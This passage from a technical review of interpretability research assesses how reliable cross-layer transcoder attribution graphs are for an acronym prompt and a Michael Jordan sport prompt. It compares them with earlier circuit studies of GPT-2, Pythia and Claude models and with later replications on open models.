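Interventions may also fail to reveal a skipped step. In the toy network, removing a lookup-table feature that represents a true answer changes the output in the same way whether the range covers both layers or only the first. If it covers both, the answer disappears because the feature writes it directly. If it covers only the first, the intermediate results disappear, so the network's own second layer fails to produce the answer. This test therefore cannot distinguish a direct path from one with an intermediate step. The LessWrong version exposes the mistake by cutting the connection between the network's two layers,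 which breaks the network even though the connection appears unnecessary in the CLT.

The researchers blame the way CLTs are trained. The sparsity penalty rises a lot when another feature activates but only a little when an active feature writes to more layers, which favours early features that skip intermediate steps. They also compared transcoders for Gemma-2-2B. With a CLT, nearly all the measured contributions to the top output came from features in layers 0 and 1, whereas with per-layer transcoders they were spread fairly evenly across layers. The researchers call this indirect evidence, because nobody knows the true circuits in Gemma. The acronym graph clearly shows some intermediate steps, but its many direct edges from words to late features might hide others.

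One commenter on LessWrong replied that such errors matter only if they lead to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. That is a reasonable standard for predicting behavior, but a missing step is an error in a claim about the steps 18L takes on a particular prompt, even if every prediction is right.

The interventions on 18L were coarse in other ways. The team changed whole supernodes and mostly checked whether other supernodes and the output moved in the expected direction. For each supernode in the acronym tests, they reported the range of layers that suppressed the logit most, so these effects are the largest they found, not typical ones. They chose the steering factors by trial and error.

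A comparison with random features would make the tests stricter. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* uses random groups with the same number of features at each layer as the tested group, drawn from outside all the labeled groups. If reversing such groups also turned "DAG" into "ADA", the result for "Group" would be weak evidence that its features have a specific role.

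Finally, the tests keep the attention patterns fixed, so they cannot show how a change would affect where the heads attend. They therefore don't test the team's explanation that "National" plays a small role because it mainly affects attention patterns.

### Checks across many features

Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader checks without hand-picked groups. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and measured how much the output probabilities changed. A feature's influence score, which counts indirect paths as well as direct ones, predicted this change best, followed by its direct edge to the logit and then its activation. This supports using influence scores for pruning.

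They then looked at pairs of features, again on 20 prompts. They removed the earlier feature across the layers from its own to two above, and measured how much the later feature's activation changed. The rank correlation between the graph's influence scores and these effects was 0.72. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the graphs ranked the pairs in exactly the same order as the measured effects, and 0 would mean no relationship. In the examples the team plotted, few pairs had a large influence score but no effect, or the reverse.

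This is stronger evidence than a few chosen interventions, but the influence scores ignore whether an effect is positive or negative, so the correlation does not show that the signs in the graphs are correct. Some pairs also have direct edges, which partly guarantee agreement.

A third check compared the local replacement model with 18L as a whole. The team made the same small change to both models at a single token position, kept attention fixed, and compared the resulting changes in activations at each later layer. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two changes was about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means their directions are unrelated. This similarity was roughly 0.6 to 0.8 across different starting layers and kinds of change.

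Agreement then declined over further layers. The predicted direction of the changes became less accurate gradually, but the predicted size could become badly wrong, especially with larger CLTs. The team suspects that the frozen normalisation is the cause, because the denominators in 18L would change along with the residual stream. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities, so the decline is not specific to CLTs.

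In the acronym graph, most of the word features are in the first few layers, and "say DA_" and "say DAG" come much later. The main claims about the acronym are therefore about effects across many layers, where the stand-in predicts 18L's detailed responses poorly.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the decline seems at odds with their successful interventions. They still put some trust in the graphs because features in their case studies typically affected the output and other features as expected, and because predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a change. They also hope that training helps, since the CLT had to reproduce the MLP outputs at every layer on a broad range of text. The toy network shows that matching every layer doesn't guarantee a trustworthy graph, although its CLT was trained on only 16 inputs.

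They conclude that the circuit descriptions may be accurate "at a very coarse level". For the two prompts, this supports claims such as that "Group" supplies the final G, or that Jordan and "sport" contribute separately to "basketball". It gives much less support to claims about the exact strength of any one arrow.

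## What other methods found about acronyms and athletes

Before 2025, researchers had studied how language models complete acronyms and recall athletes' sports, using methods that don't need a transcoder. Where their results agree with the two graphs, the finding is less likely to be an artifact of the CLT. The comparison is loose because most of these studies used other models.

### Acronyms in GPT-2 Small

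*How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) studied GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The researchers built 800 prompts such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (", which the model should continue with "WVZ". Like "DAG", these acronyms are so unusual that GPT-2 is unlikely to have memorised them. GPT-2 splits each chosen word into its capital letter and the rest, and it writes each acronym one letter at a time. On average, the logit of the right letter was 2.22 higher than that of the most likely wrong capital letter, so the right letter was typically about nine times as likely.

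Their main method was activation patching. One runs the model on the original prompt and on a corrupted version, then repeats the original run with the output of one component copied from the corrupted run. If the right letter loses much of its lead, that component carried information that the corruption changed. For "The Cane Knee Lender (CK", which should continue with "L", the researchers used three corruptions:

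- "Tandem" in place of "Lender"
- "Ego Icy" in place of "Cane Knee"
- "BJ" in place of "CK".

The first corruption identified four heads in layers 8 to 11. These heads attend from the last letter written mostly to the initial of the next word and copy it, so García-Carrasco and colleagues call them letter mover heads. The heads' weights support this, since their combined OV matrices map a word's initial to a higher logit for the same letter.

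The third corruption also did considerable damage, more than the second. The letter movers use the letter just written to find the next word, so "K" leads them to the word after "Knee". A slower route carries much the same information, with three early heads copying each word's initial forward to the next word and a fourth helping bring it to the end of the prompt.

These eight heads make up about 5% of the total. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all the other heads with averages, GPT-2 did the task slightly better. Patching the MLPs made no relevant difference.

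This seems to contradict the acronym graph, where the boxes between the prompt and the answer are all groups of MLP features. The difference is partly due to the method, because attention heads are never nodes in an attribution graph but are hidden inside its edges. A graph of GPT-2 Small would presumably show the letter movers as direct edges from the words to the logit, like those from "Digital" and "Group" in 18L.

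The tasks also differ. GPT-2 receives each initial as a separate token and only has to copy it, whereas 18L has to get the letter D from the whole token "Digital" and then find a single token that combines three letters. MLPs could therefore matter in 18L even though they don't in GPT-2.

Patching would also miss some of what MLPs do. The original and corrupted prompts both contain acronyms, and the measure compares only capital letters. A component that responds when a token is inside an acronym would have similar outputs on both prompts, so it would look irrelevant.

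### Does "National" steer attention?

Ameisen and colleagues suggest that "National" has little influence in their graph because it mainly affects where the heads attend. This is plausible because in GPT-2, the previous word and letter help the letter movers attend to the right place. In 18L, "National" and the "N" after the bracket might similarly mark where the rest of the name begins.

However, changing the earlier words in GPT-2 had a fairly small effect, because the letters already written supplied the same information. The "N" in the prompt may likewise make "National" almost redundant in 18L. If so, that would explain the small influence of "National" without a hidden effect on attention. 18L also has to read three words at once, so it may not need to find one particular word.

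One could test this by replacing "National" with "Regional" while leaving "(N" in place, once with attention frozen and once with attention free to change. If "National" works by steering attention, the replacement should have a much larger effect when attention can change.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, have since developed a way to explain attention. A head computes a score for how strongly one position, the query, should attend to another, the key. If x_q and x_k are the residual streams at the two positions and W_QK is the head's QK matrix, then

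score = x_qᵀ · W_QK · x_k.

Each residual stream is approximately a sum of features, plus a bias and an error. Multiplying out the formula therefore gives one term for each pair of features, and all the terms add up to the score. The team calls these terms QK attributions.

Suppose a head's score from the end of the "DAG" prompt to "Digital" is 5. A feature for having just written N, paired with a feature for following a word in N, might contribute 3. A feature for being inside an acronym, paired with one for capitalised words, might contribute 1.5, and biases and errors the other 0.5. The first pair's contribution would be the kind of influence from "National" that the original graph cannot show.

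The team also calculates how much each head contributes to each edge. This is hard with transcoders because an edge can span many layers, and the number of possible routes through the heads grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues therefore use sparse autoencoders, which rebuild the residual stream from a small number of active features. They place one at every layer so that each edge crosses only one layer, but effects through the MLPs are then no longer linear.

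One of their examples resembles the GPT-2 circuit. Given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". Some attention heads first mark "Sally" as a name that follows "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads look for the name of an aunt or uncle and copy it. When the team removed the features for such names from the information these heads use to find "Sally", Haiku predicted generic aunt names instead.

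The remaining examples cover antonyms, multiple-choice questions and judging whether a statement is correct. None of them involves an acronym, so the explanation for "National" is still a hypothesis. QK attributions might not be enough to confirm it, because they explain the score of each position but not yet how the positions compete for attention.

### Looking up an athlete's sport

Research on the Jordan prompt began earlier. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from Google DeepMind, studied Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 32 layers. They used prompts of the form "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball and American football, with one example about golf in front. They kept only athletes for whom Pythia gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. They found three stages:

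1. Attention heads in layers 0 and 1 bring the parts of the name together at its last token.
2. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 turn the name into a representation of the athlete, from which a linear formula can read the sport.
3. Heads in the middle and late layers copy the sport to the end of the prompt and raise its logit directly.

In the second post, the Google DeepMind team checked these stages by replacing parts of Pythia. One head in layer 16 does much of the reading in the third stage. The team replaced everything from that layer on with a linear formula taken from the head's weights, and accuracy on the three sports fell only from 100% to 98%. The same formula applied at layer 6 was right about 90% of the time. It also worked fairly well when the input was only the athlete's name. Pythia therefore seems to look up the sport as soon as it processes the name, before it reaches the question.

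The second stage cannot simply add up what each name suggests. The third Google DeepMind post explains this with Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, who both played basketball. If each first name and surname added a fixed amount to a basketball score, "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" would have the same combined score as "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan", because both pairs contain the same four names. So if both players scored highly, at least one of the mixed names would too.

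Pythia therefore needs a nonlinear step that responds to "Michael" and "Jordan" together. A single neuron could do this by adding 1 for each name, subtracting 1 and replacing any negative result with zero. The full name would give 1, and either name alone would give 0.

The team could not work out how the MLPs store so many combinations. It first hypothesised that each neuron recognises several full names and outputs every fact Pythia has stored about those people. If so, the same neurons should matter for every fact about Jordan. The team took nine such facts and removed the neurons one at a time. Except for one pair of facts, both of them years, the neurons that mattered for one fact had almost no relation to those that mattered for another.

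The second hypothesis was that the first MLPs scramble each name into a distinctive code, which the later MLPs look up. If the first MLPs did nothing else, no linear formula could extract the sport from their output. But the sport became easier to extract fairly smoothly from one layer to the next. The team thinks a weaker version of the hypothesis may be partly true, but found it very hard to prove or refute.

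One neuron in layer 5 responded more strongly to baseball players than to other athletes, and removing it made Pythia's predictions for baseball players clearly worse. But the neuron was also active on unrelated text, such as the word "External" in "External Links".

Nanda and colleagues don't find their lack of success very surprising. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball does not help anyone guess that George Brett plays baseball, so there is little reason to expect a network that memorises such facts to use intermediate steps that people can interpret. The researchers recommend treating the lookup layers as a black box and studying what later layers do with the result.

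This may explain why the "Michael Jordan" supernode in the 18L graph is such a mixture. It is also a reason to be cautious about the layer 1 feature that responds to the pair "Michael Jordan". A lookup that takes several MLP layers in 18L could appear in the graph as one early feature, much as the CLT collapsed the chain of Copenhagen features.

### How the sport reaches the answer

A year before *Circuit Tracing*, Joshua Batson, Brian Chen and Andy Jones ran the same Jordan prompt on an 18-layer model. They described the results in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), which asks readers to treat its contents as preliminary. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at layer 9 and estimated how much each feature at "Jordan" raised "basketball" relative to "golf".

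The feature that clearly ranked first is active on words such as "layup" and "point guard", so information about basketball is present at "Jordan" by the middle of the model. Many heads turn this feature into higher logits for basketball words, and the top five of these heads are in layers 11, 13 and 14. The same heads do this for baseball and tennis.

Batson and colleagues also found features for the ends of full names, which mattered for Michael Jordan and Babe Ruth but not for Serena Williams. They then replaced the surnames of a few athletes with "Smith". The model's answer stayed the same for exactly those athletes whose full-name features had mattered little. The model may therefore associate "Serena" alone with tennis but need the full name for Jordan.

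Comparing "basketball" with "golf" has a disadvantage, because it cancels out anything that raises all sports equally. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied that part as well. Working mainly with Pythia 2.8B, they divided each head's effect on the logits according to the token it came from. They found four kinds of contribution:

| Component | Main source | What it raises |
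|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | "Michael Jordan" | "basketball" or other facts about Jordan |
| Relation heads | "plays the sport of" | Many sports |
| Mixed heads | Both | Many sports, but "basketball" more than the others |
| MLPs at the last token | Probably "plays the sport of" | Many sports, without favouring "basketball" |

Most of these cannot reliably produce the answer alone. But they all boost the correct sport, so it ranks highest when their effects are added together. The subject heads are not very selective. One still extracts "basketball" from the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of".

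Chughtai and colleagues' findings strongly support the two parallel paths in the 18L graph. The path from "plays" and "sport" resembles their relation heads and MLPs, and the path from "Michael Jordan" resembles their subject heads. They used neither 18L nor a CLT, so the CLT is unlikely to have created this structure. The heads that Batson and colleagues found also support the direct edges from "Michael Jordan" to the "basketball" logit.

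The results from the 18L model and Pythia seem to conflict on one point. A basketball feature in the 18L graph receives input from both "Jordan" and "sport", so it must be at "sport" or a later token. In Pythia, the MLPs at the last token did not favour the correct sport. But Chughtai and colleagues added the MLP outputs together, which could hide a few features specific to basketball.

### Where the fact is stored

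None of these results explains how a model stores the link between Jordan and basketball. A common view is that the MLPs store facts in their weights, like a lookup table. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) propose an alternative in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. In their account, a subject's embedding is a sum of vectors for its attributes, such as a person's birthplace and occupation, and the MLP only selects the requested attribute.

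They prove that a one-layer model can store all the facts about N subjects and R kinds of question if its embedding length is proportional to R log N. Going from 1,000 subjects to a million would only double the required length. The model has about as many parameters in total as a lookup table, but it stores the facts in the embeddings.

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained small models on synthetic facts and found this structure. They then froze the MLP and gave the subjects suitable new embeddings for a different set of facts. The MLP handled these without retraining, which is good evidence that it had learned to select attributes rather than store particular facts.

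This does not apply directly to Jordan, because many people share the names "Michael" and "Jordan", so neither token's embedding can hold this one athlete's sport. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that for names of several tokens, the structure may emerge in intermediate layers. The model would still have to build it there, a step that Nanda and colleagues could not explain. Pythia's subject heads are also less selective than the MLP in this account, since they can extract "basketball" even when the question is about a country.

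Lindsey and colleagues point out that an attribution graph traces one prompt, so it cannot directly show how a model stores facts in general.

### Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin

A feature can also affect an answer by staying inactive. The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that treats names as unfamiliar by default. "Can't answer" features lead Haiku to decline a question unless features for known people suppress them. Researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about Michael Batkin, an invented person. The "can't answer" features are active for Batkin and suppressed for Jordan.

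A graph of the Jordan prompt shows only active features by default, but Haiku's answer also depends on certain features staying inactive. Ameisen and colleagues can add an inactive feature to a graph if they suspect that it matters, but finding the right ones among tens of millions is difficult. Comparing two prompts narrows the search to features that are active on at least one of them.

This circuit may also explain some of Haiku's false answers. If a name is familiar enough to suppress the "can't answer" features, Haiku may answer even when it has not learned the fact.

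18L may have no such circuit. It was trained only to predict the next token, so it may predict some sport for Batkin. It is unclear, then, whether the basketball graph is missing anything important for this reason.

### Replications on open models

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes circuit-tracer, a library that first supported Gemma-2-2B and a small Llama model. Its developers later added Qwen3-4B. It first worked with per-layer transcoders and now also works with CLTs. EleutherAI has released a separate library, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents another.

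Other researchers use circuit-tracer for different questions. *CodeCircuit* (2026) applied it to Gemma-2-2B-IT to study whether graphs can show if generated code is correct. Memory was still a constraint, so the study kept at most 8,192 features per graph and skipped prompts longer than 550 characters.

Lindsey and colleagues write that the replications reproduced many of the original findings. The finding most relevant to "DAG" is that models have features for the letters in a token, such as "begins with the letter A". These features are especially common in acronyms and rhymes, but they often fit the task imperfectly. For example, to find a rhyme for "bent", models appear to use features for words ending in "-ent", but also features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es".

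The models may really combine several rough rules that work well together, or the transcoder may have split one rule into fragments during training. Lindsey and colleagues do not know which explanation is right. The same uncertainty applies to "say D_", "say _A" and "say DA_", and the interventions on 18L do not show which explanation is right for them.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, largely followed the original method when it replicated the work on GPT-2. It used the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 should continue with a number above 11. The CLT yielded interpretable features that help with this, but some were active only for a narrow range of years. Another feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which seems useless for the task. An earlier study without transcoders had given a somewhat different picture of the same behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues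 think the narrowness probably comes from how sparse transcoders represent computation, which strengthens the doubt about the letter features.

The Jordan prompt has the better replication record. Besides the earlier work on Pythia and the 18-layer model, the Gemma-2-2B graph that Patel and colleagues used has a basketball group between the prompt and the answer. No one appears to have published a rerun of the "DAG" prompt. The closest case is the "IAS" prompt from the same collection, where Gemma only has to add a "G". An exact rerun would need a model that writes "DAG" as one token, because a model that writes one letter at a time would have the easier task that GPT-2 had.
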